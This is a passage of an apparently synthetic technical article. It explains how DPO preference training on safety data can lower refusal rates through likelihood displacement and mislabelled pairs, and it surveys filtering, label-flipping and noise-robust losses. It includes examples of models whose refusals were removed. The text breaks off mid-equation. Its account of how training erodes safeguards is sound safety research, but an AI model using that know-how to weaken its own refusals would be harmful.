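# Filtering and curating preference pairs to keep DPO training from making models less safe

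## How DPO learns from pairs and how it can make a model less safe

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses. A human rater or another model has marked one response as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

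Developers use DPO to make models give more helpful answers and decline harmful requests, but on some safety data it makes them decline fewer harmful requests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe prompts, and the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Some researchers respond to such failures by changing the loss, while others keep the loss and either delete pairs or pair the responses differently. Following what a single pair does to the model helps explain why deleting safety data could make it safer.

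### From a pair to an update

The derivation of DPO starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to find a model that earns a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, the frozen starting model. A coefficient, beta (β), sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x. For any reward function r, the best model under this goal has the form π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt-only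 term cancels, and DPO doesn't need to train a separate reward model.

For a single pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Here π_θ is the model in training, and m is the implicit reward margin: how much more the model has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to the reference model, times beta. The gradient for one pair is

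$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)\right]$$

Each training step moves against this gradient. The first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response's probability up, and the second pushes the rejected response's down. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, when the trained model and the reference model are identical. It approaches 1 if the model shifts toward the rejected response relative to the reference model, and 0 as the margin m widens. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. Beta scales the whole step and, because it is also part of m, determines how far the log-probabilities must move apart to reach a given margin. A margin of 2.8 requires them to move apart by 28 at β = 0.1 and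 by 5.6 at β = 0.5.

The label only determines which response gets the plus sign in these formulas. A comparison between a refusal and bomb-making instructions has the same form, and the same weight at the first training step, as a comparison between two polite refusals.

### A better loss and a less likely chosen response

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so different pairs of log-ratios can give the same loss. The following example shows this with β = 0.1. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the natural log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so even a good response has a strongly negative log-probability if it is fairly long.

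| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −40 | −50 | −10 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −42 | −80 | −38 |
| Implicit reward margin | 0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.059 | −0.634 |

The margin is 0.1 × (−10 − (−38)) = 2.8, so the loss, −log σ(2.8), is 0.059. Training has gone well by the measure that DPO optimises, but the chosen response is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. The loss would be exactly the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen to −35 and the rejected response's had fallen to −65.

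The chosen response's log-probability can fall even though the gradient contains a term that raises it, because both responses depend on the same parameters. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients in the brackets for the chosen and rejected responses, a small training step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. The first term is the direct increase, and the second is the overlap between the two gradients. If the overlap is larger, the step that lowers the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the chosen one's. This can happen only when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer.

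Razin and colleagues named this outcome likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods.

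Probabilities sum to one, so when the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. This displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as the same refusal in other words, but catastrophic if they are much worse, as when probability moves from a refusal to compliance. The lost probability does not necessarily go to responses similar to the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked ChatGPT's rephrasings of chosen responses during DPO on a fixed dataset and found that the rephrasings lost probability faster than the originals.

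### The single-token experiment

To see how simple a setting could produce the catastrophic form, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it, and took the 1,000 prompts about the view that ends justify means. They first put three models through one round of supervised fine-tuning. For statements that express the view, the training answers came from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps"; for the rest, they came from "Yes", "Sure" and similar words. They then ran 100 DPO steps on a single random prompt with β = 0.1, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. To rule out unstable optimisation as the cause, they discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step; at least five runs remained in every setting.

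| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen probability | Gaining tokens, similar meaning | Gaining tokens, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | `_Yes`, `_yes` | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | `_No` | `Yes`, `_Yes`, `_yes` |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | `_Yes`, `_yes` | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | `no`, `_No` | `yes`, `Yeah` |
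| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | `yes`, `_yes`, `_Yes` | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | `sure`, `_Sure` | `Maybe`, `No`, `Never` |

(An underscore marks a leading space, which makes a separate token.) The opposites "Yes" and "No" produced large falls in probability, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "Yes". The harmful shifts appeared when the two answers meant nearly the same thing. For example, "No" and "Never" both reject the statement that the ends justify the means, but training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of a token that endorses it.

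The strongest evidence for this reversal of meaning comes from OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The falls in the table are the largest between any two steps, averaged over runs, so they may not describe the model at the end of training. In the step-by-step records in the paper's appendix, OLMo-1B's "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability by step 5, in all eight surviving runs. By step 25 that probability had shifted to a lower-case "no", and by step 100 it was split between variants of "no" and "No", so the reversal was real but short-lived. The evidence from the other models is weaker. For Gemma-2B, "No" was 0.84 more probable at step 100 than at the start, so the fall in the table was a temporary dip during a large rise, and "Yeah" was among the top three gainers at step 5 in only one run of ten. For Llama-3-8B, "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the early gainers in only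 one run of five.

The effect also appeared with some other training recipes. When the researchers skipped the supervised round, it vanished for OLMo-1B but grew for Gemma-2B, where the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 by step 5 in seven of ten runs. When they replaced DPO with IPO, a related method with a squared loss, the probability of "Yes" in OLMo-1B rose by 0.50 by step 25 in all ten runs. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference among many training examples, or the supervised round before DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement also occurred in runs without supervised fine-tuning and in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt, where the preferred answer's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

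### Where the lost probability goes

The explanation that Razin and colleagues offer lies in the last layer of the model. A language model turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding. It also stores one vector W_z, an unembedding, for each token z in its vocabulary. The score of a token is the inner product of the two vectors, and the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities. When DPO trains on a pair of single tokens, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}, away from the rejected token and towards the chosen one. Every other token whose vector has a component along that direction gains as well. For any token z outside the pair, the rate of change during training is

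$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(z|x) = k\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + c$$

with k positive and c the same for every z.

In an example with invented numbers, the first coordinate of each word's vector represents affirmation and the second represents mildness. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is then (1, 2), which points partly towards affirmation because "Never" is the more negative word. The inner product of this difference with "Yes" is 4, and with "No" it is 0, so moving the hidden embedding in this direction raises the score of "Yes" and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. The subtraction cancels what the two similar words have in common, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

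The same analysis covers the chosen token. Its log-probability falls faster when the chosen and rejected vectors have a larger inner product, and when the vectors of already likely tokens point more strongly along the difference W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}. Measurements on the three models partly support this analysis. In all six settings of the table, the component of that difference perpendicular to the chosen vector was longer than the component along it; for Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16. But these lengths do not predict whether a pair's displacement is benign. In Llama-3-8B, the imbalance was greater for "Yes" over "No", which displaced benignly, than for "Sure" over "Yes", which did not.

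For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings along the two responses matter too. The researchers used that part of the theory to derive the CHES score, which measures how similar two responses are in the model's hidden embeddings. The theory is limited because it treats embeddings as free parameters, describes the change at only one instant of training, and does not predict in general which kinds of text will become more likely when responses are long. Other pairs in the dataset also interfere, most clearly when the chosen response for one prompt is the rejected response for another.

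Ren and Sutherland describe a different mechanism, the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one softmax output moves most of the lost probability to whichever other output was already the most likely, and the shift is stronger when the rejected response was already improbable. In one of their DPO experiments, the average log-probability of the sequence of the model's top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, while every other response they tracked became less likely.

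Squeezing alone does not explain displacement, however. Razin and colleagues proved that in the single-token case, if the hidden embedding stays fixed, the upward push on the chosen token always offsets the squeeze, so the token's probability never falls. The cause remains open. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) again traces the fall to the downward push on rejected answers, this time through the curvature of the loss. The accounts are compatible for the purpose of choosing data, because a developer can measure both the similarity within a pair and the improbability of the rejected response before training.

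### How studies measure the damage

Log-probabilities can show that displacement happened, but to find out whether it was dangerous, researchers sample the model's answers to test prompts and calculate two rates. The refusal rate is the share of unsafe prompts that the model declines, and the harmful response rate is the share that get an answer judged harmful. These need not add up to 100%. If a model declines 60 of 100 unsafe prompts, answers 25 harmfully and responds to the other 15 with evasions or gibberish, its refusal rate is 60% and its harmful response rate is 25%. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't tell researchers how much harmful responses have increased, especially after DPO, because a model that concentrates probability on its most likely tokens may repeat itself rather than answer harmfully.

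The attack success rate is the share of adversarial or harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, though each study defines it in its own way. Some studies use plain harmful requests, and others wrap the requests in text designed to defeat refusals. Two rates are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and the same judge of harmfulness.

### Three faults in a preference pair

A pair can make a model less safe because its label is wrong. Suppose a prompt asks how to forge a prescription, and the dataset marks working instructions as chosen and a refusal as rejected. Minimizing the DPO loss then teaches the model to comply. This can happen without displacement, and the harm grows as the probability of the chosen response rises. A label can also do harm even if it is defensible as a judgement of writing quality, as when both responses give dangerous instructions and the clearer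 one is chosen. Both cases count as mislabelled safety pairs, because the first label ranks the responses in the wrong order for safety and the second marks a harmful response as chosen.

A correctly labeled pair can still make a model less safe if its two responses are too similar. A typical example is a pair of refusals, one courteous and one curt. The courteous one is clearly better, but the difference between them has little to do with refusing, so the update may lower the probability of both refusals and raise the probability of some other response. Rechecking the label won't reveal this problem, because it depends on how the particular model represents the two texts.

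The remaining fault is a quality gap too small to make the label reliable. If an outside judge or reward model scores the two responses almost equally, the label is close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that raters would pick the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time, against 88% for a difference of 2. DPO gives both pairs the same starting weight. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* combines this fault with similarity, describing pairs as noisy when the preference signal is weak under model-based similarity measures. But responses can be close in quality without being similar, and the reverse. A brief refusal and a long, careful safety explanation may earn equal scores while sharing almost no words, and two sets of laboratory instructions may match except for one dangerous quantity that would lead a competent judge to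 score them far apart.

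## Removing safety comparisons with the wrong label

The label on a safety comparison can be wrong in three ways. It may be inverted, it may mark the less harmful of two harmful responses as preferred, or it may record which response raters found more helpful when the developer treats it as a judgement of safety. In the last two cases, the raters may have correctly answered the question they were asked, and the error comes from using their answer for another purpose. Deleting the pair addresses all three errors, while swapping the two responses or giving the label less weight addresses only some of them.

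### What the model learns from each error

An inverted pair does more damage as the model learns to disagree with its label, because the pair's weight, σ(−m), grows. If the rest of the data has taught the model to refuse, a correctly labelled pair might have an implicit reward margin m of 2 and an inverted pair a margin of −2. Their weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, so the inverted pair counts about seven times as much in the update. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, attribute DPO's tendency to overfit wrong labels to this weighting.

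A pair of harmful responses can be a problem even when its label is correct. Suppose a prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and one response names a tool while the other gives full instructions. The label correctly picks the first as less harmful, but the DPO update pushes up the probability of that response, and no term in it does the same for a refusal. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) warns that DPO reinforces harmful content in this way. Likelihood displacement makes the outcome less certain, since two similar harmful answers may both lose probability. Some of that probability could go to a refusal, but nothing in the pair ensures this.

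The effect of training on imperfect responses also depends on the starting model. Learning to answer dangerous requests vaguely makes a model safer if it previously answered them in full, but less safe if it previously refused. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on only the chosen responses of a safety dataset, and its average harmfulness score fell from 1.36 to −0.35 (lower is better). They had warned that the preferred responses in such data include toxic text, so imperfect examples can still improve a model that starts out worse. However, this was supervised fine-tuning, and DPO may behave differently.

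Labeling the more helpful response as preferred makes a model useful on ordinary prompts, but on dangerous prompts the more helpful response is often the one that complies, so the same rule rewards compliance. The wrong labels therefore cluster on the prompts that developers do safety training for.

### The PiKacHHU audit

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked two public datasets for these errors. They took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons, and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each response as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. They kept a pair only if its chosen response was safe and its rejected response unsafe. This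 left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%), which they released as PiKacHHU.

The two datasets lost pairs for opposite reasons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected ones safe. In HH-RLHF, it labeled 6.6% of the chosen responses unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected ones safe. Kumar and colleagues explain that "chosen" in PKU-SafeRLHF means the safer of two responses, which may still be harmful. For example, when a user asks how to hide a license plate in order to take free gas, the chosen response offers advice on where to put the plate. They write that "rejected" in HH-RLHF reflects lower helpfulness. When a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, for example, the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal.

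Far fewer than 88% of the labels were wrong, and the published rates allow an estimate of how many were. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the shares of unsafe chosen and safe rejected responses add up to 84.3%, but the filter dropped 84.0% of the pairs. The difference of about 0.3 points is the share of inverted pairs, which are counted twice in the sum because they have both an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. The same subtraction for HH-RLHF gives about 1.8 points. The rest of the split can be calculated from these figures, although rounding in the published percentages makes the small counts uncertain by some 50 pairs each.

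| Judge's verdict on the two responses | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 6,962 | 3,969 | 10,931 |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe (inverted) | about 140 | about 910 | about 1,050 |
| Both unsafe | about 35,600 | about 2,350 | about 37,900 |
| Both safe | about 770 | about 42,200 | about 42,900 |

Of the roughly 81,900 deleted pairs, about 1% were inverted, 46% had two harmful responses and 52% had two safe ones. The first two groups, slightly under half of the total, were mislabelled safety pairs, and the rest gave the model little information about safety. Few of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels fit Kumar and colleagues' description of them as "effectively inverted". When exactly one response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair was safe, the label marked it as preferred about 98% of the time, but most pairs had no safe response. In HH-RLHF, the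 label marked the harmful response as preferred in about 19% of the pairs with exactly one safe response.

The count of uninformative pairs is probably somewhat too high. In the Warren example, the chosen reply contains nothing harmful, so a judge that looks only at content could label both responses safe and put the pair in the bottom row of the table, even though training on it would still reward willingness over refusal. Two good answers to a cooking question would also go in that row, and deleting that pair would remove useful training in helpfulness.

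### Why estimates of label noise differ

The 82.2% figure depends on which release of PKU-SafeRLHF the auditors used, how they judged it and what they counted. Duan and colleagues took one random pair for each of 14,016 training prompts from a version described in 2023, and used a trained classifier to find toxic text in preferred responses. Kumar and colleagues used more than three times as many pairs, cited a 2024 description of the dataset, and had a general-purpose model apply a written policy. The two methods can give different results for a polite reply that helps with a crime. Sampling one pair per prompt also changes the mix of pairs, because prompts with many pairs no longer count for more.

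The meaning of "chosen" varies even within this family of datasets. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and took the more helpful response as chosen. A developer who does the same should expect many more inverted pairs than the 2% in the audit, where "chosen" meant safer. That version of the dataset also labels each response as safe or unsafe, so the developer can find the inverted pairs without a separate judge.

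Wang and colleagues cite a usual noise rate of 20% to 40% for real preference datasets. They count a pair as noisy only if its order is wrong, so a correctly ordered pair of harmful responses would count as clean. By that definition, PKU-SafeRLHF is one of the cleanest datasets available, with about 2% of its decidable safety comparisons reversed. Yet the judge called four in five of its chosen responses unsafe.

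### Errors by the judge

Filters also make mistakes, and these leave a larger share of bad pairs in datasets that had more of them to begin with. Take 1,000 pairs, 800 of them with an unsafe chosen response, and assume that the judge recognises every rejected response as unsafe. If it misjudges 7% of the safe chosen responses and 7% of the unsafe ones, it keeps 186 of the 200 good pairs and 56 of the 800 bad ones. Bad pairs then make up 23% of the 242 that remain, down from 80% but more than three times the judge's 7% error rate. In a dataset like HH-RLHF, with 66 unsafe chosen responses per thousand, the same judge would keep about 5 bad pairs and 869 good ones, so less than 1% of the filtered set would be bad.

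The 7% comes from a test of GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Kumar and colleagues drew 200 model answers to harmful prompts, half of which the judge had called safe and half unsafe, and two of them labelled the answers without seeing its verdicts. Their labels matched the judge's on 93% of the answers, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama-Guard-2-8B and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5. But the judge had called 13 of the 112 harmful answers safe, and only 1 of the 88 safe answers unsafe. With those error rates, the example would end with about 198 good pairs and 93 bad ones, so 32% of the kept pairs would be bad.

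These rates may not hold for PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF, because the test used answers from trained models rather than responses from those datasets. The judge must have done better on the rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. It labeled only 2.1% of them safe, so it cannot have missed much more than 2% of the harmful ones, unless it also flagged many safe ones by mistake. Chosen responses are milder and probably harder to judge. Errors on them also matter more, because a harmful response labeled safe stays on the chosen side.

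A second judge could remove many of these errors. If two judges each err on 7% of responses, independently of each other, and both must approve the chosen response, the example keeps 173 good pairs and about 4 bad ones, so about 2% of the kept pairs are bad. Real judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Kumar and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both to clean the data and to score the trained models. If it overlooks some type of harmful answer, it will leave such answers in the training set and also miss them when scoring the trained models.

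### Training on the pairs that remain

Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on PiKacHHU. They started from "abliterated" versions, from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour, so that safety had to come from the new training. The harmful response rates below, before and after standard DPO, are averages over three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI).

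| Model | Before training | After DPO on PiKacHHU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% |

About 7,400 cleaned pairs per model were enough to prevent most harmful answers to plain requests. The models remained more vulnerable to deliberate attacks, which succeeded 37.4% of the time on average across five methods. Deleting so many pairs of safe responses did not make the models overcautious. They wrongly refused at most 1.6% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. But the models had almost no tendency to refuse to begin with, so this is a weak test of whether the deletions cause overcaution.

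The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the cleaning. The researchers wanted to compare training orders, so they trained every method in their main comparison on the same cleaned pairs, including the baseline, standard DPO in random order. Isolating the filter's effect would require training the same model on the raw pairs, on the filtered pairs, and on a random sample of the raw pairs the same size as the filtered set. Without that sample, a difference could come from the amount of data rather than its quality.

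### Flipping instead of dropping

An inverted pair has the right two responses in the wrong order, so swapping them makes it a good example. SafeDPO, which Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses safety labels to do this. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the method swaps the responses when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. It also adds a safety margin Δ for every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so the loss for those pairs becomes −log σ(m − Δ), where m is the implicit reward margin. With Δ = 2, such a pair starts with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5 and keeps a sizeable weight until m is well above 2.

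Neither step repairs a pair in which both responses are harmful. The flipping rule does not apply, the safety margin is zero because both responses have the same safety label, and either order would mark a harmful response as preferred. Nguyen and colleagues mention no further rule for such pairs when they describe SafeDPO. Their own method, BSO, swaps inverted pairs and then drops every pair in which both responses are unsafe.

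Both steps follow from a reward with a penalty for harm, r(x,y) − C·s(x,y), where r measures helpfulness, s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and C sets the size of the penalty. If C exceeds the largest possible difference in helpfulness, a safe response always has a higher reward than an unsafe one, which justifies the swap. With a large C, the best model also gives almost no probability to either of two unsafe responses, so their order hardly matters. Using a very large C directly in the loss made training unstable, but changing the data orders the responses in each pair the same way without that problem.

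In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, SafeDPO produced a larger share of harmless answers than supervised fine-tuning but lost some helpfulness. BSO did better on both measures, but it changes the loss as well as the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of swapping or dropping.

The PiKacHHU audit suggests that swapping could add about 910 pairs to the 3,969 that the filter kept in HH-RLHF, an increase of 23%, and about 140 to the 6,962 it kept in PKU-SafeRLHF. Those 140 are doubtful, because the judge would produce about as many false inversions if it mistook the rejected response for a safe one in just 0.4% of the pairs with two harmful responses. Flipping such a pair puts the more harmful response on the chosen side, whereas wrongly dropping a pair only wastes an example. A developer with an imperfect judge therefore has good reason to flip pairs in HH-RLHF only after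 a second check, and to drop them in PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Softening the labels

Other methods keep every pair and allow for the chance that its label is wrong. They usually assume random flips, meaning that each label is reversed with the same probability e, which is below one half. At the start of training, every pair has weight ½, so flipping a label exactly reverses that pair's gradient. On average, random flips therefore multiply the starting gradient by (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, which shrinks it but doesn't change its direction. At a flip rate of 20%, the expected gradient is 60% of its size with correct labels.

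Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss of a pair as labelled, so that ℓ(−m) is its loss with the responses swapped. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed for this problem in 2023, mixes the two. Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts one from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

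Label smoothing limits how confident the model becomes. Its gradient reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − e, which is a margin of about 1.4 for e = 0.2, and pushes larger margins back down. This helps against overfitting but weakens the early signal further. Robust DPO restores the signal. When its loss is averaged over random flips, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and ℓ(m) is left with a factor of (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e. The loss is divided by the same factor, so its expected value is exactly the loss that clean labels would give.

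| Flip rate e | Standard DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

The table gives the expected starting gradient as a fraction of the gradient with clean labels, when the developer knows the flip rate e. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on robust DPO's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To keep that bound constant, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%. For a single pair, the weight in robust DPO levels off at e/(1 − 2e) as the margin grows, instead of falling to zero. At e = 0.2 that is one third, so the loss keeps pushing rejected responses down long after standard DPO would have almost stopped.

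Wang and colleagues compared these losses on helpful-base, the part of HH-RLHF about helpfulness, after flipping some of the labels at random. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-5 compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. With no added flips, the trained model won 85.4% of comparisons under standard DPO, 85.3% under label smoothing and 88.0% under robust DPO. With 40% of the labels flipped, it won 69.8%, 70.9% and 84.4%. Their own loss, UDPO, did slightly better, at 90.8% with no added flips and 85.6% with 40% flipped. UDPO gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. It needs only an upper limit on the flip rate, whereas they argue that label smoothing and robust DPO need an accurate estimate. These win rates measure only helpfulness, so they do not show whether the models gave fewer harmful answers.

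### Why safety errors are not random flips

Errors that come from mistaking helpfulness for safety can outnumber correct labels on some kinds of prompt, whereas random flips leave the correct label in the majority on every kind. In a set of 1,000 pairs, for example, 900 might concern harmless prompts and have correct labels, while 100 concern dangerous prompts and 80 of those are inverted. The overall flip rate is 8%, so under the theory 84% of the signal remains. On the dangerous prompts, however, the expected starting gradient is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 times the clean one, which pushes the model towards compliance. Robust DPO with e = 0.08 divides every starting gradient by 0.84, which turns −0.6 into about −0.71 and so strengthens the push towards compliance.

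The audit does not show that any real dataset is this bad. In HH-RLHF, about 19% of the pairs with one safe response were inverted, well below half, though the rate could be higher for particular types of request. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a developer correcting for the rate of about 2% would change almost nothing, and the tens of thousands of pairs with two harmful responses would stay in the training set at nearly full weight. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary between examples, but each rate must still be below one half.

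*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) judges each pair separately, using its implicit reward margin to sort it as clean, flipped or tied during training. After a short warm-up with standard DPO, the method subtracts a running average from each pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation, which gives a score z. The support for "clean", "flipped" and "tied" is z/τ₁, −z/τ₁ and −|z|/τ₂ respectively, plus a constant for each, where τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the method separates them. A softmax turns these values into weights. If the constants are equal and both τ values are 1, a pair with z = −1 gets a weight of 0.79 for "flipped". The loss then combines standard DPO, DPO with the responses swapped, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. If none of the three labels clearly has the most support, the pair gets mostly standard DPO.

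PLC-DPO worked well against randomly flipped labels. Cho and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on the Nectar-60k dataset and compared the result with a model trained by standard DPO on the same data. PLC-DPO won 50.0% of comparisons when they added no flips, which is no improvement, and 72.3% when they flipped 30% of the labels. ROPO, an earlier method that combines filtering with a modified loss, won 69.3% with the flips but only 25.9% without them. In another test with 20% flips, PLC-DPO's average weight for "flipped" was 0.47 on reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others, so it detects reversed labels only roughly. The win rates here are also general and don't measure how often the models respond harmfully.

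Systematic safety errors would be harder for PLC-DPO to handle. The implicit reward margin starts at zero for every pair, however firmly the starting model refuses, so the evidence about one label comes mainly from what the model has learned from the others. If most labels on dangerous prompts favour compliance, the model will drift toward compliance during the warm-up, and the few correct pairs will have the lowest margins. PLC-DPO could then mistake them for flipped pairs and train the model against refusing. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. An outside judge that reads each response for safety does not depend on what the other labels taught the model, although it makes errors of its own.

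## Measuring when two responses are too similar

A filter has to measure how similar two refusals are in the model's representation of them, because that determines whether they are too similar to train on. Two texts can be close or far apart in that representation whether they share nearly every word or none.

### Edit distance and last embeddings

An early proposal was to measure similarity by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In *Smaug* (2024), Arka Pal and colleagues linked likelihood displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. As *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts, they observed that DPO can reduce a model's accuracy on such pairs, and they added a term to the loss to keep the log-probabilities high. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two responses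 as an important cause of displacement. Its examples include a pair with "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected response, though a pair of identical responses has no effect by itself because their gradients cancel.

Edit distance is a poor measure of similarity for safety data. "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" differ in one word out of five, but only one is a refusal. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but assisting here would be wrong" have no words in common, but both are refusals. A filter that dropped the pairs with the smallest edit distances would delete the first pair, which is the useful comparison, and keep the second.

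Another candidate is the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, the vectors that the model computes after processing the prompt and each complete response. This measure comes from the model, but only from the end of each response, whereas DPO changes the probability of every token in the response.

### From the gradients to the CHES score

Razin and colleagues derived a measure that covers every token. The chosen response becomes less likely when the overlap between the two responses' gradients, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, exceeds ‖g⁺‖², so a useful score should estimate the difference between the two.

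Let h⁺ₖ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token k of the chosen response. At that point the model also makes a prediction error, ε⁺ₖ, which is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the actual next token is 1 minus its predicted probability, and every other entry is minus the predicted probability. The gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the unembedding matrix is the sum of the products ε⁺ₖ(h⁺ₖ)ᵀ over all positions. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore a sum over pairs of positions, in which each term multiplies the similarity of two errors by the similarity of two embeddings. For training on a single pair, this gives

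$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(y^+|x) = w\Big[R \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;+\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle\Big]$$

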